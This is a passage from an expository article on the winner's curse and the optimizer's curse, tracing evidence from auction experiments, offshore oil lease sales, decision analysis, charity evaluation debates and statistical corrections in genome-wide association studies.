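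Some of the improvement with experience came from the worst overbidders going bankrupt rather than from learning. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) found in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* that average profits became positive after these bankruptcies but remained far below the equilibrium prediction.

The same pattern appeared when Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal to everyone. In equilibrium, this should raise the seller's revenue, because bidders with middling signals learn that the prize is probably worth more than they thought, and the others raise their bids in response. In small groups, revenue rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it fell by $1.79 per auction, when theory predicted a rise of $1.78. Bidders who have overestimated the prize have reason to bid less when they learn of someone else's low signal.

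The economists Robert Hansen and John Lott suggested that the losses might reflect rational gambling. Participants could lose no more than their cash balance, so someone with almost nothing left had little reason to avoid a risky bid. Kagel and Levin replied that balances were rarely that low. In simulations with ε = $30, a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. Such gambling would also produce more aggressive bids in small groups, but the participants bid more aggressively in large ones. In *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, Lind and Plott (1991) repeated the experiments but gave participants a guaranteed income from other auctions, which almost eliminated bankruptcies. The results largely confirmed the original findings.

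To address another objection, that students are poor substitutes for professionals, Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin recruited construction managers who bid for contracts as part of their job. The managers did no better than the students. Thaler quotes the experimenters' explanation that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own industry, which they could not apply in the laboratory. The result therefore does not show that these managers lose money on real contracts.

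### Whether oil companies overpaid

*Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales* (Mead, Sorensen and colleagues, 1980) covers 1,223 leases that the federal government sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. Companies abandoned 62% of them without producing anything, and another 15% produced oil or gas but lost money. The leases returned 11.43% a year before tax, compared with 19.81% for American manufacturing companies.

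Mead and colleagues concluded that competition was intense and that the government had received more than a fair price. They compared the federal leases with 271 leases that the state of Louisiana had issued in the 1940s. The state leases attracted an average of 1.4 bids each and returned 18.98%. Their promise helped draw more companies into the federal sales, where the early leases off Louisiana attracted an average of 3.68 bids each and returned only 7.84%. Without the winning payments, the state leases and the full set of federal leases had almost the same return, so the difference came from the price rather than the quality of the tracts. The price could have been too high because bidders ignored the winner's curse or because they were all too optimistic after the earlier success. Lowering bids to account for selection would correct only the first error.

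Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas from the same period. They discounted future income at 5% after inflation and assumed that companies expected oil prices to remain steady, as they had for two decades. On these assumptions, the companies made an average profit of $1.63 million per tract, so whether the industry as a whole overpaid depends partly on the return it should have earned.

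Their finding on competition is harder to explain away. Of the 1,200 tracts, 1,056 were wildcat tracts, in areas whose geology was not well known. Profits on these tended to fall as the number of bidders rose and were negative for tracts with seven or more bidders, even though such tracts contained more oil and gas than average. This pattern would appear if companies failed to increase their correction with the number of rivals, but also if they corrected properly for the number they expected without knowing how many would bid. *A Model for the Distribution of the Number of Bids* notes that some offshore leases received more than a dozen bids and many received none. In Kagel and Levin's example, a company that expects four bidders corrects by 60% of ε. If seven bid, it should have corrected by 75%, but if only two bid, 33% would have been enough. The company would overpay for tracts that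 drew more bidders than it expected and make up for this on the others.

Hendricks and colleagues also calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. The average profit would have been $3.76 million per tract, more than twice the profit on tracts the companies actually won. The companies thus won the tracts they had overvalued, as the theory predicts, but most had shaded their bids enough to stay profitable. Texaco was an exception and would have lost $1.18 million per tract on the full set, so its problem was consistent overestimation as well as selection.

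In another test, Hendricks and colleagues multiplied all of one company's bids by the same factor and left its rivals' bids unchanged. For 12 of the 18 companies and groups of companies, the most profitable factor was below 1, which suggests that these bidders bid too much. But the gain over the actual bids is itself subject to the winner's curse, because the researchers chose each factor for its high profit on tracts whose outcomes were already known. For some companies, the best factor also depended on one or two tracts.

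A third explanation for the pattern is that companies colluded, taking turns to win cheaply on tracts that attracted few bids. Hendricks and colleagues found little evidence for this, since colluding companies should have been able to gain by raising their bids. Kagel mentions that complaints about the winner's curse could have been a way to persuade rivals to bid less. A later survey, *The Role of Information in U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1995), argues that equilibrium models predict the outcomes of these sales accurately. The oil data show that winners' estimates were too high, but not how many companies failed to allow for it. The laboratory evidence is stronger on that point because the experimenters knew the true values and the number of bidders.

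### What a single decision maker does not face

A company choosing among its own projects has no rival bidders and no seller to overpay, so it has no reason to apply the strategic discount. It still has to correct for selection, but differently than a bidder would, because its projects have different true values and it can see all of its estimates.

A bidder sees only one estimate of a tract, which makes the problem harder. Someone with all the estimates could combine them, and Bazerman and Samuelson note that a simple average is enough if the estimates are independent, unbiased and equally well informed. An open auction reveals some information about the other bidders' estimates. In the version Kagel describes, the price rises until one bidder remains, and everyone can see when the others drop out. With seven inexperienced bidders and ε = $12, losses averaged $1.80 in open auctions and $3.75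 in sealed-bid auctions. More experienced bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own signals with those of the bidders who had already dropped out.

A bidder's rivals may also know more about a tract than it does. Hendricks and colleagues examined 116 tracts next to ones that companies already owned. These neighboring owners had learned about the local geology. They won 61 of the tracts and kept 42% of the value of the oil and gas after drilling costs. Other companies made zero profit on average on the tracts they won. Besides the noise in its own estimate, a company without a neighboring tract had to consider why a better-informed rival had bid less.

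An informed seller can cause the same trouble when there is only one buyer. In a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman devised and Thaler reproduces, a company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know its value and accept any offer that at least matches it. If the buyer offers $60, the owners accept only when the company is worth $60 or less to them. It is then worth $30 on average to them and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. On average, the buyer loses a quarter of any accepted offer up to $100, yet more than 90% of participants made a positive offer. In a later experiment, 69 business students tried the problem 20 times with feedback, and only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

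The buyer learns something about the company from the owners' decision to accept. When a firm chooses among its own projects, no seller has to accept an offer, so the choice gives the firm no information beyond the estimates it already has.

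## The optimizer's curse in decision analysis, 1974 to 2026

Firms usually choose investments by estimating what each project will earn and approving the ones that look best. When they later audit the approved projects, they often find that they earned less than estimated. K. C. Brown pointed out in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (1974) that this can happen even if the estimates are right on average. Firms reject projects with low estimates, so an audit covers many projects that analysts overestimated and few that they underestimated.

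Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, defined postdecision surprise as the value a decision produces minus the estimate made beforehand. A positive surprise brings elation, and a negative one brings disappointment.

Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, brought the problem to decision analysts, who advise organizations by calculating an expected value for each option. The paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. The analysis seems fair, but she is skeptical because similar recommendations have disappointed her before. Smith and Winkler concluded that her skepticism is justified and that their profession had not properly understood why.

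### Where the disappointment comes from

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value that analysts would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In a passage that Ben-Haim reproduces, they contrast a $50,000 consulting study with a full analysis that might cost millions. The executive normally never learns the true value, only the outcome, which also depends on luck, so a single bad result is little evidence about the estimate's accuracy. Over many decisions the luck averages out, and the average surprise approaches the average difference between true value and estimate.

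Their central proposition, which the two inequalities given earlier prove, is that this average is zero or negative if the executive always takes the highest estimate. Writing out the terms also shows what the disappointment consists of. With s for the chosen option and b for the truly best one,

V(s) − μ(s) = [V(s) − V(b)] + [μ(b) − μ(s)] + [V(b) − μ(b)].

The first bracket is the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's estimate, and the second is the value lost by choosing wrongly. Neither can be negative. The third averages to zero because the estimate of b is unbiased. If the executive has any chance of choosing an inferior option, she should therefore expect some disappointment.

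For three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and a noise of 1, the two parts add up as follows.

| Separation Δ | Average lead in the estimates | Average value lost | Expected disappointment | Figure printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted Smith and Winkler to the mistake they corrected in 2007. The printed figures match the average lead alone. A simulation would produce them if it subtracted the true value of the best option, instead of the chosen option, from the highest estimate. This calculation omits the value lost through wrong choices, which is more than half of the disappointment at Δ = 1.

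Smith and Winkler also discuss the "value added" by an analysis, which is the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the plan the organization would otherwise have followed. The existing plan was not selected for its high estimate, so its estimate remains unbiased and the difference is overstated by the full expected disappointment. If three plans are equally good and one is already in place, the analysis adds no value, but on average it appears to add 0.85 times the standard deviation of the noise in the estimates.

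### Conditioning on the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by their posterior means because, as Senn also pointed out, an estimate can be unbiased for a given true value, but the executive knows only the estimate.

Suppose a company has 100 possible projects. Eighty will earn nothing and 20 will earn $10 million each. The estimates are correct half the time, $10 million too high a quarter of the time, and $10 million too low a quarter of the time.

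| | Estimate −$10m | Estimate $0 | Estimate $10m | Estimate $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects worth $0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Projects worth $10m | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average true value | $0 | $1.1m | $3.3m | $10m |

The estimates in each row are unbiased. The 20 good projects have estimates of $0, $10 million and $20 million, which average to their true value of $10 million, and the estimates of the worthless projects average zero. But the executive knows only a project's estimate and therefore has to read down a column. Of the 30 projects with an estimate of $10 million, 20 are worthless, so a project in this group is worth $3.3 million on average.

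Picking the option with the highest adjusted estimate doesn't bring back the optimizer's curse if the prior is right because, as Dawid argued, choosing an option by its estimate adds no information beyond the estimates themselves. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the curse should return, since the adjusted figures are just new estimates.

Ranking by posterior means also leads to better choices than ranking by raw estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* left this point implicit, according to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives a short proof. For any set of estimates, let k be the option with the highest posterior mean and j the option with the highest raw estimate. Each option's posterior mean is its average true value given those estimates, so k is worth at least as much as j on average. Because this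 holds for every set of estimates, it also holds on average across all of them. The gain is zero when both rules always pick the same option.

### What an analyst needs

To calculate posterior means, an analyst needs a prior for the class of projects, the accuracy of the estimates, and the correlation among their errors. Records of similar completed projects can supply all three if the firm kept the original forecasts. When the mean of the class is uncertain, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which assigns that mean its own distribution. The estimates then shrink toward a weighted average of the analyst's prior mean and the average of the current estimates.

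Correlation between estimation errors is easy to overlook. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, several strategies for developing a new product all depend on the same probability of technical success. If the analysts overestimate that probability, they overestimate the value of every strategy.

In a hypothetical example, ten projects come from a class whose true values average $20 million with a standard deviation of $10 million. Estimation errors also have a standard deviation of $10 million. This year's ten estimates average $30 million, and the highest is $50 million.

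| Errors | Average of the ten after correction | Top project after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $25m | $35m |
| 90% of the variance shared by all ten projects | $21m | $39m |

If the errors are independent, each project's corrected estimate keeps half of its distance from $20 million. If most of the error is shared, the high average of the ten probably comes from a common mistake, such as an optimistic oil price, and the correction removes almost all of the average's excess over $20 million. A common mistake cannot cause the differences between projects, so those differences are more trustworthy and the top project keeps more of its lead. An analyst who ignored the correlation would overvalue the portfolio and undervalue its best project.

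Shared errors reduce the expected disappointment from choosing by raw estimates, but Smith and Winkler found that positively correlated true values increase it. Options with correlated true values tend to be close together in value, so noise determines their ranking more often.

### Oil forecasts and their outcomes

Smith and Winkler acknowledged that the curse is hard to demonstrate in real data. Firms have other reasons to overestimate, and an audit usually shows only the total error. Linder reviewed 35 capital-project studies published between 1954 and 2002 and concluded that over-optimism seems to be a relevant problem. But over-optimism would produce disappointment even without selection.

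The best records come from Norway, where companies must report forecasts for each oil field to a government agency. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, compared each field's production with the forecast made when companies decided to develop it. They allowed for late starts by counting from the actual first year of production. For 32 fields they could reconstruct a probability distribution for output over the first four years. Of these, 27 produced less than the median forecast, and only 10 produced an amount within the forecast range, which should have contained about 80% of outcomes.

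Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, extended the comparison to 71 forecasts. Average output in years two to five was 75% to 85% of the expected amount. They tested whether 16 characteristics, including field size, water depth, oil price and reservoir quality, could predict which forecasts would be too high or otherwise poor, but none of their models had any predictive power.

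Bratvold and colleagues discuss honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation as explanations, but not selection. Selection probably contributes, because the data include only fields that companies chose to develop, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. After two calendar years, almost 60% of Nesvold and Bratvold's fields had produced less than the low forecast and about 25% were within the range. The remaining 15% or so had produced more than the high forecast, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Choosing fields because their forecasts were high should make such results rarer. The ranges were therefore too narrow, and shrinking the central forecast would not widen them.

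Nesvold and Bratvold also made forecasts from the production histories of abandoned fields, ignoring everything the operators knew about the new field. These reference class forecasts were more accurate than the operators' own. In Bayesian terms, the method replaced each estimate with the mean of its class. A posterior mean would combine the estimate and the class mean, but the result suggests that the operators' uncorrected estimates deserved little weight.

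*Naive Calibration* (2022) studies a problem with using such records to correct new estimates. An entrepreneur has data only on the projects she carried out, and she subtracts their average shortfall from every new estimate. She then accepts fewer projects, and these have even higher raw estimates and larger average shortfalls, so she lowers her estimates again. The paper mentions oil extraction as an industry with this kind of data, citing Chen and Dyer (2007) on reserves that turn out smaller than estimated.

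Suppose, for example, that true returns average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, and any positive return is worth having. Shrinkage halves every estimate without changing its sign, so the firm should accept every project with a positive estimate, which is half of them. Those projects fall short of their estimates by 0.56 on average. If the firm subtracts 0.56 from new estimates, the projects that still pass fall short of their raw estimates by an average of 0.76. If it keeps updating the deduction this way, the deduction settles at about 0.87, and the firm accepts only 27% of projects. Because the right correction is half of each estimate, a constant deduction is too large for modest estimates and too small for the highest.

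### Gelman's decision trees

Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the same problem independently and published *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees* in 2007. To value a decision tree, an analyst averages over the possible outcomes at points where chance determines what happens, and takes the maximum over the options at points where someone chooses.

Averaging and taking a maximum are each simple alone, because an average of averages is an average and a maximum of maximums is a maximum. A tree that mixes them has to be evaluated branch by branch, which takes a large sample or a long computation. Gelman and his co-authors considered evaluating a random sample of outcomes instead and inferring the whole tree's value statistically. They showed that the most natural estimate is biased.

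Adding more branches does not remove the bias. Suppose a plan covers 1,000 situations, each with two equally good actions, and the estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate in each situation is 0.56 too high on average. Averaging over all 1,000 situations removes nearly all the random variation, but the result is still about 0.56 too high.

They used simulations to compare hierarchical Bayes, which Smith and Winkler also used, with a second correction, the parametric bootstrap. In the parametric bootstrap, the analyst fits a model to the data, generates artificial data from it, and repeats the whole analysis on the artificial data. Because the true values in the artificial data are known, the analyst can measure how much the procedure overestimates the tree's value.

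Gelman returned to the paper in July 2026 in *The optimizer's curse*. He wrote that other researchers had cited it only three times and suggested that its dry title might be partly to blame. He considered Smith and Winkler's paper better because it argued more strongly that the problem matters. Smith and Winkler analyze one choice among many options of differing uncertainty, while Gelman analyzes many choices between two options. He regards both as cases of one principle.

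### The dispute over the prior

The remedy became part of a debate about charity in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones, and should adjust them toward a prior. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser wrote that some skepticism would be justified if someone showed Karnofsky a complex calculation that work on existential risks from artificial intelligence has astronomical expected value. He recommended combining the estimate with an appropriate prior.

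A commenter replied that this missed Karnofsky's difficulty, which was comparing moderate, fairly certain estimates with enormous, very uncertain ones. The shrinkage formula does cover that case. If the prior for lives saved per grant is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 10 lives with a standard error of 10 shrinks to 5, while an estimate of 1,000 lives with a standard error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.1.

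The second result comes almost entirely from the shape of the prior, which makes a true value of 1,000 practically impossible. If one charity in a hundred really saves 1,000 lives and the rest follow the original prior, the estimate of 1,000 becomes about 16, and the uncertain charity moves ahead. The ranking therefore depends on how common extraordinary charities are, and neither a better estimate of the first charity nor more careful algebra would settle it.

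Several other readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that anyone could know the right prior. One imagined a contest between a technical analyst and an executive who relies on common sense. The analyst wins if all the prior estimates are equally uninformative, and the executive wins if the formal analysis gives every option the same score, so assuming either case settles the question in advance. Ben-Haim asks where the required distributions come from, as does *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025). A 2019 post, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, applied the objection to charity evaluation. It argued that the Bayesian remedy replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve, which is what it calls a wrong-way reduction, because the remedy requires a prior that nobody has.

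Taking estimates at face value amounts to assuming an extremely wide prior, so refusing to choose a prior does not avoid the problem. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that analysts' priors are usually wider than the real distribution because they reflect ignorance. A prior that is too wide makes the correction too small, but the correction still goes in the right direction.

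A decision may also need less information than a forecast. Suppose that one program has an estimated benefit of 10 with a standard error of 2, a second has an estimated benefit of 30 with a standard error of 30, and the prior is normal with a mean of 5. The second program has the higher posterior mean only if the standard deviation of true benefits exceeds about 15. An evaluator who is confident that it is much smaller can choose the first program without estimating it exactly. If the plausible range includes 15, the choice depends on the prior.

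Ben-Haim's own proposal does without probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option whose estimate could be most wrong without falling below it. For a single option, this robustness is

(estimate − minimum)/scale of the error.

Suppose one option has an estimate of 100 with an error scale of 30, and another has an estimate of 80 with an error scale of 10. If the minimum is 60, their robustness values are 1.3 and 2.0, so the second is more robust. If the minimum is 75, the values are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first is more robust. The method replaces the prior with a minimum that the decision maker has to justify, and it does not produce a corrected forecast for the chosen option.

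If the evaluator can run another study, a new estimate of the selected option provides a forecast without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the average surprise is zero if the first estimates determine the choice and a second, independent set supplies the forecast. The drawback is that the second set cannot inform the choice. If the evaluator switches to another option after seeing a poor second estimate, the result no longer applies.

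*The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the optimizer's curse by the pseudonymous writer titotal, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. Gelman praised its plain explanation and examples, and noted that it discusses policy implications but contains no new technical material. Charities that distribute a standard treatment can build a prior from earlier trials, much as Nesvold and Bratvold built forecasts from abandoned fields. Evaluators have no comparable record of outcomes for efforts to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

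## Genetic association studies since 2001

Geneticists can get a million estimates from a single study, whereas a company that wants to learn a prior from its own past projects may have only a few dozen projects. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read the DNA of thousands of people at positions where people commonly differ, called variants. For each variant, they estimate the association with a trait, such as the average difference in height for each copy of one version of the variant.

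Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a standardized effect, z, whose noise has a variance of 1. Most variants have little or no effect on a given trait, so testing a million of them at the usual 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore report only variants with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million. An estimate must be at least 5.45 standard errors from zero to pass this threshold.

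Genetic effects that pass a study's significance threshold usually look smaller when researchers measure them again in other people. Zhong and Prentice (2008) called this the "winner's curse" in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*, taking the name from Capen and his colleagues' paper on oil leases.

### Ranking and thresholds

Geneticists distinguish two ways that selection exaggerates effects. Ranking bias comes from selecting the top-ranked variants out of many. If a million independent variants all had no effect, the highest z-score would still average 4.86. Threshold bias comes from reporting a variant only if its estimate passes a fixed threshold. It would exist even in a study of one variant, because a variant with a modest effect can pass only if noise inflates its estimate.

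| True standardized effect | Chance of passing 5.45 | Average estimate when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 33% | 6.1 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 8.0 |

The first three variants have quite different true effects, but their published estimates would be almost the same. In *Large Upward Bias in Estimation of Locus-Specific Effects from Genomewide Scans*, Göring, Terwilliger and Blangero (2001) found this pattern in linkage studies, an older design that follows the inheritance of DNA regions through families. They showed with simulations and algebra that the estimated effect at a significant location can be almost unrelated to the true one. They argued that a single data set of realistic size cannot be used both to find a gene and to measure its effect reliably.

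They also tried to correct the estimates, but considered the results unsatisfactory and recommended measuring effects in a separate sample. The recommendation is sound, but if researchers have no second sample and set aside part of the first, they find fewer genes and measure their effects less precisely. Most later work has been on corrections that use only the original data.

### How much effects shrink in replication

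*The projack*, a paper on correcting for ranking bias, gives an example from a study of psoriasis. The original researchers compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people at about 480,000 genetic variants, then re-measured ten of the most significant in 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1, which means no association, the second time. The strongest, originally 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

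When *BR-squared* applied a bootstrap correction to studies of psoriasis and of a blood-sugar measure, the estimated effects of many variants fell by more than half. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. A replication study of one of these variants, planned from the uncorrected estimate, would have had less than a quarter of the participants it needed, and its failure could have looked like evidence against a real association.

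Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested whether a winner's curse correction could predict replication across a whole field. Of the 332 papers they found on measurable traits that had attempted to replicate their results, 100 reported enough information to analyze, covering 1,652 independent locations in the genome. The uncorrected effects implied that 90.7% of the associations at these locations would replicate at the 5% level. Correcting for the significance threshold lowered the prediction to 53.8%, and 48% actually did.

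The remaining gap had two explanations. Some papers had looked for an effect in people of a different continental ancestry, and others had reported the largest sample available instead of the number of people measured at each location. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the correction predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. The choice of papers could have produced this agreement, but Palmer and Pe'er checked one of their two criteria directly. When they redid the calculation for the same 707 locations with the maximum sample sizes, the prediction no longer matched the results.

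### Four corrections applied to two variants

The main corrections need only each variant's estimate and standard error, which researchers often publish even when they cannot share the underlying DNA data. The corrections are easiest to compare in a hypothetical study of a million independent variants, of which 990,000 have no effect. The true standardized effects of the other 10,000 follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 9. About 850 variants pass the threshold, including one just above it, with z = 5.6, and one far above it, with z = 10.

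An analyst who knew this distribution could use ordinary shrinkage. Estimates this high almost never come from variants without an effect, so the analyst would keep 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of each estimate. The true standardized effects therefore average 5.0 for variants with z = 5.6 and 9.0 for variants with z = 10. Each correction is meant to approximate these averages without knowledge of the distribution.

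**Conditional likelihood.** Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, correct each significant variant separately. Ordinary likelihood asks how probable the estimate z would be for each possible true value μ. Their version asks how probable it would be given that the estimate passed the threshold c:

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)].

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. The denominator is the probability that a variant with true value μ passes the threshold in either direction. Dividing by it favors small true values, because variants with small true values rarely pass and, when they do, land just past the threshold.

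One estimate is the μ that maximizes L, and another is the average μ when L is rescaled into a probability distribution. Ghosh and colleagues also proposed the midpoint between the two. For z = 5.6, the maximum is at 0.5 and the average is 2.6, so the midpoint is about 1.5, and the method removes far too much. For z = 10, all three estimates remain 10.0 to one decimal place, because nearly any variant with a true value around 10 would have passed.

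**Empirical Bayes.** *Empirical Bayes Correction for the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Studies* (Ferguson et al., 2013) applies Tweedie's formula to all the variants in a study. As in Efron's work, the slope in the formula comes from a smooth curve fitted to the histogram of estimates. If the fitted curve were exact, the method would give the right answers for both variants, 5.0 and 9.0.

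As in Efron's example, the curve is least reliable in the tails, where the most significant variants are. Only about eight of the million variants here would have z above 10. MRCIEU, a research unit at the University of Bristol, demonstrates the corrections on simulated data with 33 significant variants. Empirical Bayes reduced the most significant estimate, with z of about 7.3, by only 4%. The next two methods reduced it by 28% and 24%, and both had smaller errors over the 33 variants as a group.

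Ferguson and colleagues handled the tails by combining their estimate with the conditional likelihood estimate, giving more weight to the one with the narrower interval. Another method makes the logarithm of the curve linear beyond the tenth most extreme estimate at each end, so that a few variants cannot bend it.

In *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse can predict signals*, Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016) adjust p-values for the false discovery rate and then convert them back into standardized effects. Corrections for multiple testing move p-values toward 1, which corresponds to a z of zero, so the adjustment shrinks the estimated effects toward zero.

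The adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of variants and divides it by the variant's rank, where rank 1 is the most significant. It also keeps the adjusted values in the original order. In the example, z = 5.6 has a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ and a rank of about 766, so its adjusted p-value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to z = 4.2. The same steps reduce z = 10 to 8.8.

The method takes ten lines of code and runs far faster than empirical Bayes, but no theorem guarantees that the converted value equals the average true effect. Here it shrinks the estimate too much for the variant near the threshold. Bigdeli and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their simulations, but the method still had low total error because its estimates varied little.

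They also tested it on real data, using an early study of schizophrenia to predict which regions of the genome would become significant in a study about four times as large, where each standardized effect should double. They predicted 46 regions, and 34 overlapped the 105 that the larger study found. The early study had already found 11, and 18 of the 34 lay in a single stretch of chromosome 6. The larger study also included the earlier data, which made agreement more likely.

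Sun and Bull first used the bootstrap to correct for the winner's curse. They repeatedly redrew participants from the original data to see how much an effect shrank outside the sample in which it was detected. *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* found that several versions worked and recommended one that shrinks estimates directly when a study has little power. These methods require each participant's DNA data.

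Amanda Forde, Gibran Hemani and John Ferguson proposed a version for published estimates in 2023, in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*. It treats the estimates as though they were the true values and adds a second dose of noise:

1. For each variant, draw a new estimate from a normal distribution centered on the original estimate, with the same standard error.
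2. Rank the variants by their new standardized effects.
3. At each rank, record how far the new standardized effect exceeds the original one for the same variant.
4. Fit a smooth curve to these excesses, and subtract its value from the original estimate at the same rank.

The curve pools information from neighboring ranks, so one round of simulated noise is enough. In the example, the bootstrap reduces 5.6 to 4.7 and 10 to 9.0. It overcorrects the lower estimate because the original estimates are more spread out than the true values. Many variants with no effect have estimates of 2 or 3, which the simulation treats as true values. The added noise raises some of them to around 6 and inflates the apparent excess there.

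| Method | z = 5.6 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Conditional likelihood, maximum | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Conditional likelihood, average | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Empirical Bayes, exact curve | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| False-discovery-rate transformation | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Bootstrap | 4.7 | 9.0 |

### Simulated traits and the UK Biobank

Forde and her co-authors compared the methods on simulated and real data. Their main simulations had a million variants in blocks of 100. Variants within a block were correlated, because people tend to inherit nearby stretches of DNA together. They varied the number of participants (30,000 or 300,000), the share of the trait's variation that genes explain (30% or 80%), and the share of variants with an effect (0.1% or 1%). They simulated 100 data sets for each of the eight combinations and measured each method's root mean squared error over the significant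 variants.

The bootstrap was among the best methods in all eight, and it reduced the error by 15% on average. Conditional likelihood often gave a larger error than no correction, especially with 300,000 participants.

For the real data, they used body mass index, type 2 diabetes and height in the UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information, with about 333,000 people for each trait and 7.9 million variants. They split the people at random into halves, selected variants and corrected their estimated effects in one half, and checked the results against the uncorrected estimates from the other half. They then swapped the halves, which gave six comparisons across the three traits.

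The estimates from the second half also contain noise. This noise is independent of the noise in the first half, so on average it adds its variance to the squared difference between the two estimates. Forde and colleagues subtracted that variance to estimate the mean squared error against the true effects. The result can be negative when there are few variants. The table gives these mean squared errors multiplied by 100,000.

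| Data set | Significant variants | No correction | Conditional, maximum | Conditional, average | Empirical Bayes | False-discovery-rate | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index 1 | 6,908 | 65 | 167 | 71 | 33 | 39 | 33 |
| Body mass index 2 | 7,951 | 148 | 162 | 65 | 58 | 56 | 57 |
| Diabetes 1 | 31 | 641 | 811 | 1,004 | 719 | 2,390 | 1,964 |
| Diabetes 2 | 76 | 358 | 217 | 116 | 252 | −130 | −40 |
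| Height 1 | 70,020 | 142 | 457 | 285 | 116 | 115 | 111 |
| Height 2 | 70,634 | 206 | 408 | 239 | 141 | 149 | 148 |

The empirical Bayes column gives results for a version that forces the fitted density to fall steadily away from its peak. For body mass index and height, the bootstrap reduced the error by 40% on average, about as much as empirical Bayes and the false-discovery-rate method did. Forde and colleagues concluded that none of the three was clearly best.

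Conditional likelihood did worst on height, the trait with the most significant variants. It uses only the variant's estimate and the threshold, so it gives the same answer for z = 5.6 regardless of the results for other variants. In the hypothetical study above, that answer was far too low. With a tenth as many participants, the variance of the true standardized effects would fall from 9 to 0.9, and variants with z = 5.6 would have true values averaging about 2.5, so the conditional average of 2.6 would be nearly right. In the simulations, too, conditional likelihood looked best for small studies of traits that many variants affect.

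This helps to reconcile the result with Palmer and Pe'er's success, because they also corrected only for the threshold. Their 100 papers averaged about 18,000 participants each, compared with about 166,000 in each half of the Biobank data. They also predicted a total number of replications, in which errors for individual variants can cancel. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, instead added a prior to handle small studies. Their estimates varied less than those from conditional likelihood and were more accurate when power was low.

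Every method did badly in the first diabetes comparison. Of its 31 significant variants, 29 had larger effects in the second half of the data, the opposite of what the winner's curse predicts. The 31 were so strongly correlated that only two remained after Forde and colleagues removed those that largely duplicated others. Noise in one signal can therefore affect many variants at once, and a correction that is right on average can easily be wrong for so few signals. Forde and colleagues suggest using these methods only with at least 30 independent significant signals.

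At a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, thousands of variants passed for every trait, including diabetes, and every method improved on the raw estimates in all six comparisons. Empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and the false-discovery-rate method cut the error by 65% to 70% on average. Almost any shrinkage helps at this threshold because more of the variants that pass it have little or no true effect.

### Conditions that favored correction

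Geneticists could estimate the right amount of shrinkage because each study measures so many variants. Efron and Morris had 18 batters, whose averages were barely enough to estimate the spread of true ability. With a million variants, geneticists can also estimate the shape of the distribution of true effects, including how many variants have no effect. Neighboring variants are correlated, so the effective number is smaller, and clusters of correlated variants can create false peaks in the tail of the fitted distribution.

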